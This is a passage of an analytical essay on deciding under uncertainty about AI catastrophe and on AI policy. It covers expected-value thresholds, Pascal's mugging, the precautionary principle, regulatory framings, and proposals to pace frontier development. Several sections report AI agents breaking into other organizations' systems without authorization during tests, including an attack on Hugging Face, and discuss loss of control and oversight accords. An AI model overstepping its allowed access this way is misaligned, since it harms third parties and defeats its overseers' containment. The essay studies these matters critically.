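| Probability of the disaster | Average loss averted | Cost of preparing | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| 1% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 10 | 1 | 9 |

Preparing wastes nine-tenths of the money at the low end of the probability range and returns ten times what it costs at the high end. Two people who disagree only about the probability could therefore reach opposite decisions.

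One response is to average over the range. Someone who spreads their belief evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that the true figure is as likely to lie between 0.1% and 1% as between 1% and 10%, gets an average of about 2.1%. That is over the threshold, so they should prepare. But most of this average comes from the top of the range, so the decision depends on how seriously they take the most worried people. If they thought 3% was the highest reasonable estimate, the same method would give about 0.9%, and they should do nothing.

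In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay written for an AI forecasting contest, Bates puts the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%. He warns that an average is misleading when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. His warning is sound as a description of what people believe. But when a choice can't wait and the goal is to minimize expected loss, the average is the right number to use, because the rare bad cases account for most of that loss.

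The other inputs deserve as much attention as p usually gets. If the preparations would avert only 1% of the loss, the threshold rises from 1% to 10%. If they would make the disaster worse, r is negative and no probability justifies them. A doctoral researcher commenting on Marcus's newsletter suggests working out what probability would change a particular decision before arguing about the probability itself. This would shorten many debates, since people who disagree about p may be on the same side of the threshold.

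### Can anyone know the probability?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object that nobody has a sound way to estimate p for human extinction. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but AI has never caused an extinction. Proposed comparisons, such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution, are no guide to whether anyone will lose control of a superintelligent system. A good theory can sometimes stand in for past cases. Astronomers estimate how often huge asteroids strike by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, and use physics to work out the damage, but no such theory exists for AI.

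The rest is a matter of judgment, and people's judgments differ widely. After months of debate in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI expert still gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. With the 1% threshold from the example, the typical AI expert would prepare and the typical superforecaster wouldn't.

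A forecaster's good record on other questions can't settle whom to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second might therefore overstate a one-in-a-million risk 10,000-fold, but their scores would hardly suffer because such events almost never happen. Telling the two apart would take about 100 million forecasts with one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

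They conclude that governments shouldn't restrict AI development based on such numbers. Their reason is partly political: a state that limits people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and a forecaster's hunch doesn't provide one. They still favor policies that would help on balance even if the risk were negligible.

A product manager at Metaculus replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilities make people accountable, because others can check who has been consistently right about AI. Such checks are possible for benchmark scores and revenue, where Narayanan and Kapoor already accept forecasting, but not for extinction. One of their readers made a better objection, that uncertainty also applies to their side of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI would probably increase existential risk. That is also a forecast about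 an unprecedented event, and they have no more past cases to support it than their opponents do.

A government that refuses to estimate p still has to decide whether to prepare. If it declines to spend 1 in the example, it is acting as though p were below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor argue persuasively that a precise estimate shouldn't justify a costly or coercive policy by itself, but their argument gives much less support to treating an unknown risk as small. They also trust the superforecasters' estimates more than the AI experts', though the superforecasters in that tournament were further off than the experts about AI's progress in mathematics.

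Past harm from AI is a limited guide to the risk of extinction. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal explains that a trend line through the few deaths so far would probably imply a tiny risk, but it would describe present technology rather than the future systems people worry about.

Smaller harms do have a record. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had entered other organizations' computer systems without authorization during tests that the companies had meant to contain. These incidents contradict the argument, made by some skeptics, that present AI systems are too weak to do damage by themselves. Systems that can break into computers can do harm, even if they often fail at office work. But the incidents don't show that AI could cause a catastrophe, because a break-in is far less serious and people had configured some of the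 tests badly.

For losses on this scale, the rule doesn't depend on extremely small probabilities. If a break-in costs 50, and spending 1 on better containment would halve the chance of one, the spending is worthwhile when that chance starts above 4%. After several incidents in one year, a lab that tests such agents would struggle to defend an estimate below that.

### Pascal's mugging

The rule also has a flaw that Yudkowsky himself described in 2007 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned into a short story in 2009. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks a man for his wallet, and promises to return the next day with an enormous reward obtained by magic. When the man doesn't believe him, the mugger answers that there must be some tiny probability that he is telling the truth, and raises the reward until even that small chance of getting it is worth more than the wallet. If the man goes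 by expected value, he should hand over his wallet.

The threshold C / (rL) shrinks toward zero as L grows. If the loss in the earlier example rises from 1,000 to 10 billion, the threshold falls from 1% to one in a billion. Nobody can tell whether an unprecedented disaster is more or less likely than that. Narayanan and Kapoor think much of the concern about AI depends on assuming an enormous loss, because some people count every human life that might ever exist as part of the loss from extinction. On that view, even a tiny reduction in the risk outweighs everything else governments do.

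Philosophers have proposed several solutions, including limiting how much any loss can count and ignoring probabilities below some cutoff. But a limit implies that beyond some point additional deaths hardly matter, and any cutoff is arbitrary. A more practical defense is that claims about astronomical stakes are easy to invent, and many support opposite actions. For example, a second mugger could promise the same reward for keeping the wallet.

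Most arguments for preparing don't need astronomical stakes. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post about an essay by the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, argues that a risk with more than a tiny probability isn't a case of Pascal's wager. People sensibly buy fire insurance against risks well under 1% a year. A useful check is whether a measure would still be worthwhile if the disaster could kill only people alive today, or even a small fraction of them. The Pascal's mugging objection is serious if the measure is worthwhile only when the potential loss includes trillions of future people.

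### The precautionary principle and false alarms

The precautionary principle seems to let people act without estimating how likely a harm is. In a well-known version from 1998, scientists and activists at Wingspread in Wisconsin declared that people should take precautions against threats to health or the environment even when scientists haven't fully established cause and effect.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong version of the precautionary principle forbids everything, including the precautions. Blocking nuclear power may lead to more coal use, which also kills people, and delaying a risky drug harms the patients it would have saved. The principle seems to favor one option only because people notice some risks and overlook others. Pausing AI development might prevent a disaster or postpone a cure, and the principle provides no basis for choosing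 between those risks.

Sunstein still thinks that when the worst outcome is catastrophic and nobody can assign probabilities, it can make sense to choose the option with the least bad worst case, provided that this doesn't cost too much or create comparable dangers. This principle is narrower, and the argument again depends on C and r.

The swine flu program of 1976 shows how a precaution can go wrong. In February a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a flu virus that resembled the 1918 pandemic virus, and several hundred others there had probably caught it. President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. By mid-December about 40 million people had received the vaccine, but the virus had not spread beyond the base. The vaccine appeared to cause roughly one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, per 100,000 recipients, and officials stopped the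 program.

Officials had reason to fear a pandemic, given what flu had done in 1918. But in a review for the government, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg criticized them for treating making the vaccine and injecting it as a single decision. Manufacturing had to start early to be useful, but officials could have waited to vaccinate people until there was a sign that the virus was spreading. The side effects came only from the injections.

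People still disagree about whether the millennium bug was a false alarm. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so they could have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars on repairs, by common estimates, and very little broke on January 1. Engineers credit the repairs, and they had found many serious faults in testing. Skeptics such as the economist John Quiggin point to countries and small businesses that did far less and also had few problems. The comparison is suggestive but imperfect, because those countries and businesses depended less on old computers and benefited from repairs that software suppliers had already made. Fixing the systems that ran banks and power stations was probably worthwhile, but much of the remaining work could have waited until something failed.

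Successful preparation creates this ambiguity because it removes the evidence that it was necessary. False alarms will also be common for anyone who follows the rule. If a government prepares for 100 separate threats, each with a 2% chance of occurring and the same costs as in the earlier example, it spends 100 and averts losses of 200 on average, so the policy is a good one. Yet about 98 of the threats never materialize, and critics can call each of those preparations a waste.

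The calculation leaves out how false alarms affect later warnings. If people ignore the next warning after hearing 98 false alarms, that loss should be counted in C. C should also include the benefits people give up while they wait, which may be the largest loss if the technology is useful.

### Paying to keep the option open

There are choices between preparing fully and doing nothing. Neustadt and Fineberg's point about the vaccine is an example of option value, the benefit of being able to decide later with better information. Suppose the probability in the earlier example is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%. Preparing immediately yields an average net gain of 4.05. If someone could first learn which figure was right and prepare only if it was 10%, they would gain 4.5 on average.

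Waiting is therefore better, but only if the information arrives in time. If the probability of that is q, and preparing is impossible otherwise, waiting is worth 4.5q, which beats acting immediately only when q is above 90%. This is why the argument about fire alarms matters in practice. Etzioni thinks "canaries", such as fully self-driving cars, would warn of human-level AI while there was still time to respond. Yudkowsky thinks people would argue about any such sign. He has been right so far about self-driving cars, as the dispute over Waymo's taxis shows.

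Readers of Yudkowsky's essay suggested a partial remedy. People obey fire alarms largely because schools and offices hold drills, so it might help to choose a signal in advance, even a somewhat arbitrary one, and practice responding to it. A lab or a government could commit to taking specific steps if a model passed a named test. It could then wait for that result and act on it without first having to win an argument about what it meant.

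Small early steps can also make us more likely to be ready. Szilard assigned his chain reaction patent to the British Admiralty in 1936 to keep it secret. This cost almost nothing, and it would have done little harm if no element could sustain such a reaction.

Some measures bring benefits even when the disaster never comes. If a preparation has side benefits worth B, the threshold falls to

p > (C − B) / (rL)

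With B at 0.9, the threshold in the example drops from 1% to 0.1%, so preparing at least breaks even across the whole disputed range. If B is larger than C, preparing is worthwhile at any probability. For instance, a hospital that keeps tested backups is better off after an ordinary power failure or ransomware attack, whatever happens with AI. People who disagree about AGI can support such measures for their own reasons.

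But a measure that everyone can accept may do little against the disasters that the most worried people fear. The reader who told Narayanan and Kapoor that uncertainty cuts both ways added that policies should also be helpful on balance if the risk is high. Backups would help a hospital restore its records after a cyberattack, for example, but would not help against an engineered pandemic. The measures that might avert the largest losses, such as delaying a powerful model, often have few side benefits and serious drawbacks, so whether to adopt them still depends on the disputed probability of disaster.

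## How does the disagreement shape policy?

People's support for delaying or banning a powerful AI model depends partly on how likely they think a disaster is and partly on what they think the main problem is. Two officials who expect the same rapid progress can want opposite policies if one fears losing control of AI and the other fears losing to China. The argument over whether progress is overstated therefore affects policy less directly than it seems to.

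### Four framings

A framing is a way of describing an issue that makes one problem central. Four are common in AI policy:

| Framing | Main problem | Evidence | Favored measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal technology | Misuse and accidents where defenses are weak | How societies adapted to earlier general-purpose technologies | Resilience, meaning stronger defenses across society, along with audits and transparency |
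| Approaching superintelligence | Developers may lose control of rapidly improving systems | Capability trends, AI's role in AI research, break-ins by agents during tests | Outside evaluators, power to block models, speed limits or a ban |
| AGI as a myth | Companies use a vague promise to raise money and avoid accountability | The missing definition, the flaws of present systems, and who profits | Rules on present uses and limits on the companies' power |
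| National competition | A rival country might take the lead | AI's economic and military value, the cost of rules, past warnings that failed | Few restrictions at home, often with limits on chip exports |

Viewing AI as a "normal" technology can still justify regulating it. Thompson points out that new technologies normally produce monopolies that require government intervention, and go through dangerous early years before regulation catches up, as happened in American meatpacking and coal mining. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, the education writer Audrey Watters (2026) objects that the word "normal" presents AI as the next step in inevitable technological progress. She cites the historian David Noble, who argued that corporate and military interests shaped factory automation in postwar America. Her objection to the word is fair, but it applies less well to Narayanan and Kapoor's theory,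 because they think institutions have a lot of control over how a technology spreads.

The AI Now Institute complains that people use AGI to end arguments. It cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed the climate impact of data centers because people won't organize to solve climate change, but AI might solve it. The institute replies that the obstacles to solving climate change are mostly political, so more capable AI wouldn't remove them. It also points to the Reagan administration's Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion seeking general advances in AI and failed by its own standards.

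Some of the AI Now Institute's evidence is out of date. In 2025 it cited scholars who thought large models could only reflect and remix what people had already made, a view that is harder to defend after the mathematical proofs of 2026. But its questions about who profits from AI and who bears the burdens still apply if the models are capable, since a data center uses the same electricity whether or not its model can prove theorems.

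President Trump has been the most prominent advocate of the competition framing. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him rejecting a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". Some people who want few restrictions still want some rules. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, a proposal from October 2025, would stop states from passing several kinds of AI law for three years. It would also require the biggest developers to disclose how they test for dangers, and leave courts free to hold them liable for harm.

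These framings can overlap. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants to slow AI development and keep advanced chips from China. The AI Now Institute thinks warnings about extinction feed the arms race, because they make it seem even more important to keep such a dangerous technology from China.

### Should governments restrict dangerous models?

In May 2026 Thompson argued that AI's dangers justify "extraordinary" government action. He accepted the normal technology view of jobs and growth but not of safety. In passages that Kapoor and Narayanan quote, he argued that AI is abnormal even among general-purpose technologies, because some of its risks emerge without its developers' knowledge. He concluded that governments may have to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

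Thompson didn't define "extraordinary", so Kapoor and Narayanan did in their reply. They call an intervention more extraordinary if it responds to expected harms rather than demonstrated ones, if it restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and if it bypasses ordinary lawmaking, for instance by emergency declaration. An intervention needs stronger justification the more of these features it has.

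Kapoor and Narayanan oppose nonproliferation, which means limiting who can build or obtain a technology, mainly because they think it wouldn't last. Controlling nuclear weapons has taken inspectors, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. It was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make. But the main techniques for building AI are widely known, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best private ones. To delay the spread of AI by more than those months, a government would have to restrict downloadable models and online access to capable ones, and perhaps control what researchers may publish. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of restrictions to say in advance where they would stop.

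They also cite earlier restrictions that went too far. In the 1990s the American government limited exports of encryption software, proposed keeping a way to read private messages, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and later government decisions ended the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. They admit that one example counts against them, since terrorism with dynamite led governments to expand surveillance and people accepted it.

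Instead, Kapoor and Narayanan would invest in resilience. When worms began spreading across the internet, companies built safer browsers and operating systems, distributed fixes faster, and paid people who reported flaws, and nobody restricted access to computers. Fuzzers, programs that feed software strange inputs until it fails, have long found flaws on a scale no person could match. They are free to everyone, but defenders benefited more because they had better access to their own systems. To guard against biological attacks, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI.

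The physical bottleneck in AI is training, which takes enormous numbers of advanced chips that few companies can make, but copying a finished model takes almost none. Export controls can therefore delay a rival that wants to build its own model, but they do little once somebody publishes or steals one.

The comparison with fuzzers is also limited, because a fuzzer finds a flaw but leaves a skilled person to work out how to exploit it, whereas an AI agent may be able to carry out the whole attack. Defenders' success with fuzzers shows that they can adapt to better ways of finding flaws, but it is weaker evidence of what happens when complete attacks become easy.

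A short delay could still help defenders prepare. Suppose a hospital needs 24 months to replace its vulnerable software, and attackers are about to get a tool that exploits it:

| | Attackers get the tool now | Attackers get it in six months |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement takes 24 months | 24 months exposed | 18 months exposed |
| Replacement takes 12 months | 12 months exposed | 6 months exposed |

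In this example, faster replacement helps more than the delay, and doing both helps most. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree, calling voluntary testing before release a mild intervention that could give defenders time to prepare. Their disagreement with Thompson is therefore mostly about compulsory and lasting controls.

Kapoor and Narayanan's case is weaker when the developer's agents cause the harm. During a test in July 2026, two months after their reply, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No criminal had misused the product, so a rule about how OpenAI runs its tests would fall on the company responsible. It would also respond to a harm that had already occurred. By their own standard, a law requiring better containment would hardly count as extraordinary.

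Resilience also requires work that governments have often done badly. Kapoor and Narayanan say it takes legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, while a president can restrict a few companies alone. As of May, they had seen no concrete federal action even on measures that both sides supported, such as audits and protection for outside safety researchers. They want to fix the ordinary policymaking process, which would help with every later technology too. But anyone choosing a policy now should compare restrictions with the resilience that governments are likely to fund, which may be much less than they recommend.

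### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics of AGI often say that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms such as discrimination and misinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They registered their plans before collecting data, then ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They showed participants news headlines that described AI as a catastrophic risk, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits, and then measured how worried people were about different risks.

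Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them much more. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim, that worrying about one danger leaves less worry for the other.

But legislatures have limited time, and a foundation that funds research on superintelligence can't spend the same money on studies of hiring software. Hoes and Gilardi measured the public's immediate reactions to headlines, so their results don't show how politicians or funders divide their attention. Their experiments also didn't test the AI Now Institute's separate claim that frightening stories about AI advertise its power and so encourage people to use it.

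The fight over state AI laws is some evidence that the two concerns can support each other. Amodei, who often warns about catastrophe, publicly opposed a ten-year ban on state regulation. Hanna and Bender, who have different fears, also opposed the ban and blamed it partly on the promise of AGI. The House passed it in 2025, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. One vote can't show that the two concerns never compete for attention.

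### Do companies exaggerate for gain?

AI companies benefit when investors and customers think their products are powerful, and even warnings can serve as advertising. Quartz said a January 2026 essay by Amodei about AI's dangers also read like "a positioning statement". Alberto reports that some readers took Amodei's call for a slowdown in September as marketing before Anthropic's share offering. Large companies may also want rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, as Blaze Media's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) argues.

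Companies also have reasons to play down progress. A company that calls its model dangerous risks regulation, lawsuits and limits on sales. OpenAI, for example, had to restrict Astra's hacking abilities after rating them critical. Under the old contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI and Microsoft stood to lose. Some critics have interests too, since they sell books or newsletters.

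A motive is a reason to give a statement less weight, but it doesn't make the statement false. How much a statement should change a reader's mind depends on how likely the company would be to make it in each case:

odds afterward = odds before × P(statement if true) / P(statement if false)

Suppose a reader thinks a company's claim about its new model is equally likely to be true or false. If the company would make the claim 90% of the time when it was true and 80% of the time when it was false, hearing it should raise the reader's confidence only from 50% to about 53%. Because the claim adds so little information, the reader needs to look at tests by outsiders.

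OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of break-ins by their own agents are more informative than their launch announcements, because a company is unlikely to make an embarrassing admission that is false. If a company would report such a break-in half the time when one had happened, but only 2% of the time when none had, a reader who started out 50% confident that one had happened should become about 96% confident after seeing the report. In the Hugging Face case, the victim had also disclosed the attack before OpenAI identified its agents as the likely cause.

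Actions that cost money are also better evidence of sincerity than words. Eleven days after Anthropic's share offering, Amodei published a second essay calling for limits. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reproduces his statement that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The reported delay is some evidence that he wasn't only promoting the offering, although outsiders can't easily tell how much it cost.

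Blaze Media's column also cites Amodei's record against him. He was OpenAI's research director in 2019, when the company withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, over concerns about fake news, impersonation and spam. The column notes that GPT-2 "didn't destroy civilization". OpenAI had warned of lesser harms, but the episode is a fair example of a developer overestimating a model's danger. It is a better reason to demand evidence for the next warning than to assume the warning is false.

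### How long should governments wait for evidence?

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem that applies to any new technology, now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but people don't know enough about its effects to tell what to change. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is so widespread that changing it is slow and expensive. Health experts objected to leaded gasoline in the 1920s, for example, but couldn't prove how much harm it would do. When stronger evidence arrived decades later, car engines and refineries depended on lead, and the United States didn't finish phasing it out for ordinary cars until 1996.

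Collingridge recommended choices that people can easily reverse if they turn out to be wrong, rather than bans on whatever governments can't predict. By this standard, publishing a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) deserves more caution than offering the model online, because a company can switch off an online service but can't recall every downloaded copy.

The first *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio and an international group of experts published in January 2025, describes an "evidence dilemma" for AI. Governments that act early may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for stronger evidence, a dangerous ability may appear before anyone is ready. Collingridge was mainly concerned with technologies that become entrenched over many years, whereas this dilemma can arise much faster because a model may gain an important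 ability before it has any customers.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding too much evidence makes governments neglect some risks. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research to delay regulation. The evidence about AI is also lopsided, because companies choose what to disclose, and harms that have happened before are easier to study than new ones. Casper and his coauthors therefore want governments to start by requiring the information they lack. They list 15 regulatory goals for this, including model registration, independent evaluation and incident reporting.

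Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, including Narayanan, argue in the *Science* article *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025) that scientific understanding should guide the choice of rules. They also want policy to produce more evidence through better disclosure, testing and protection for independent researchers.

Both groups would have governments require companies to disclose more. When evidence is still missing, Casper's group worries more about harmful delay, while Bommasani's worries more about rules that don't fit the risks. Disclosure rules are a sensible place to start because they help under either view and are easy to change. But they aren't enough on their own, because if a developer disclosed that its new model was dangerous, the government would still need the power to act.

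This argument shaped AI law in California. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe, objecting that it wasn't based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems were developing. He then asked a group of experts for advice. Their report supported transparency, and in 2025 he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The call for evidence delayed regulation by only a year, and the disclosures required by the new law provide more evidence.

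### What politicians call it

In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told a conference on the European Union's budget that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, but now expected it in 2026. She used this to argue that the next long-term budget had to be flexible. That November, dozens of scientists asked her to retract the statement, objecting that it repeated AI companies' marketing and had no scientific basis.

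The scientists were right to ask for her evidence, because the heads of AI companies are poor sources for a government forecast unless someone independently checks their claims. Her prediction was also too vague to grade. By the end of 2026 AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis but still failed at many ordinary office tasks, so people could argue either way about whether it had "approached" human reasoning. However, her conclusion about the budget didn't depend on the prediction, because a seven-year budget should leave room for surprises whether AI advances quickly or stalls.

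The Trump administration went further on September 29, 2026, when Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in most official writing. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the order, and MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* quotes its explanation that the new name conveys "the true capabilities" of the technology. Trump's own reason was that "artificial" makes it sound fake.

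Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system that surpasses people at practically everything, but the order uses it for whatever the law already calls AI. According to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, that legal definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. A program that recommends films therefore qualifies as superintelligence. The order adopted the name before there was a new legal definition, which it gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to propose.

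On the same day, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers of oversight. Companies are to monitor their models during training and use, including for unintended hacking. An internal team is to check whether those controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator is to check again, and a committee of independent board members is to make sure problems get fixed.

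The accord creates no new legal requirements, though *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard points out that it doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a standard test, so each company could choose lenient ones. The dramatic name reflects the superintelligence framing, while the light enforcement suits an administration worried about competition. But a skeptic who cares only about present systems could support nearly everything in the accord, since monitoring software for unintended hacking is a good idea however intelligent the software is.

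The United States and China did not agree on a name for their AI talks. Axios reported in September that Washington had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. Both governments still expected the same meetings and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The names could matter later if one side argued that today's systems fell outside a dialogue on superintelligence. For now, Washington's own definition makes the two terms equivalent.

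### Pacing the frontier

The most detailed proposals for a slowdown come from Amodei, who heads a company that would have to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, he gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had begun to help build its successors, so progress had sped up sharply since about the summer. The second was the Hugging Face attack, which convinced him that a more capable group of agents with similar flaws could cause a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

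Amodei thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because models were too weak to show the dangerous behavior that researchers wanted to study, so nobody had a good use for the extra time. He says today's models do show this behavior, and that even a year or two could therefore greatly reduce the risk. This is a better argument than urgency alone because it explains what a delay is for. Critics can also check whether companies actually use the time on safety research.

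He proposed starting with outside evaluators who work inside each company with access like an employee's, which Anthropic committed to immediately. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of AI development, with help from governments because some coordination could be illegal. Finally, democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, including China's. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that he also wanted tighter limits on chips and chipmaking equipment going to China. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to Alberto. A country is unlikely to join a slowdown that seems designed to keep it behind, so the limits on chips make an agreement with China harder to reach.

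On November 30 Amodei turned the idea into proposals for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on self-improving AI, and a slower pace. Common Dreams reports that under the proposals the government could block unsafe models, and companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Amodei still rejects a complete pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable".

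People who want stronger limits doubt that these measures would work. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says an uncooperative company could easily write a risk report that satisfies the law and reveals little. He adds that the embedded evaluators haven't received the full access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. This is a serious problem for the plan, because nobody can verify a slowdown without that access. But he agrees with Amodei that states should be free to pass stricter laws and that obeying a federal law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits, even though both positions go against Anthropic's interests.

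The proposals score about halfway on Kapoor and Narayanan's scale. They are precautionary, but they would go through Congress and restrict the companies that would create the risk. They also don't replace resilience. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic's June 2026 framework paired rules for developers with investment in society's defenses against cyber and biological attacks.

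### Writing laws without defining AGI

A law has to specify whom it covers, and lawmakers have mostly avoided the argument over AGI by using things they can count. The usual measure is the number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model:

| Law or proposal | Main test |
|---|---|
| European Union's AI Act | Abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
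| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Anthropic's June 2026 proposal | More than 10²⁵ operations, plus either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion a year in AI research spending |
| Hyperdimensional's 2025 proposal | Annual research spending for safety disclosures, and monthly users for disclosing how a model is meant to behave |

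Illinois lawmakers took up another transparency bill, SB 315, which Anthropic supported along with California's, according to The Decoder.

A developer can estimate its computing use before training begins, so it knows whether the rules will apply. People who think AGI is close and people who think the term is meaningless can also agree on the number. The European law treats computing power only as a sign of capability, so a company can argue that its model isn't especially capable despite crossing the threshold, and the Commission can designate an especially capable model that falls below it.

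A computing threshold becomes a worse guide to a model's abilities as training gets more efficient. If the computing power needed to reach a given level of text prediction halves every eight months, as Anson Ho and colleagues estimated, then matching a model trained with 10²⁵ operations would take about 4.4 × 10²³ operations three years later. The new model would have similar abilities but fall far below the threshold. The Decoder reports that Anthropic would review its thresholds at least once a year and eventually replace them with tests of capability. But those tests would face the same problems as other measurements of AI, including that models do better or worse depending on the harness.

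Revenue tests exempt small companies from safety rules, which partly answers the complaint that such rules help large ones. These tests can miss a well-funded lab with no product to sell, but Anthropic's alternative test, based on research spending, would cover it. A fast-growing newcomer would still face the rules eventually, and by then its larger rivals might have helped write the standards.

The bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, so it can't avoid defining the term as easily. Casar describes the target as AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams. The bill could limit computing power instead, but that would ban some harmless models and allow some dangerous ones. A test of whether humans can control a system would be closer to what Casar wants, but regulators would need to apply it before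 anyone built a system that failed.
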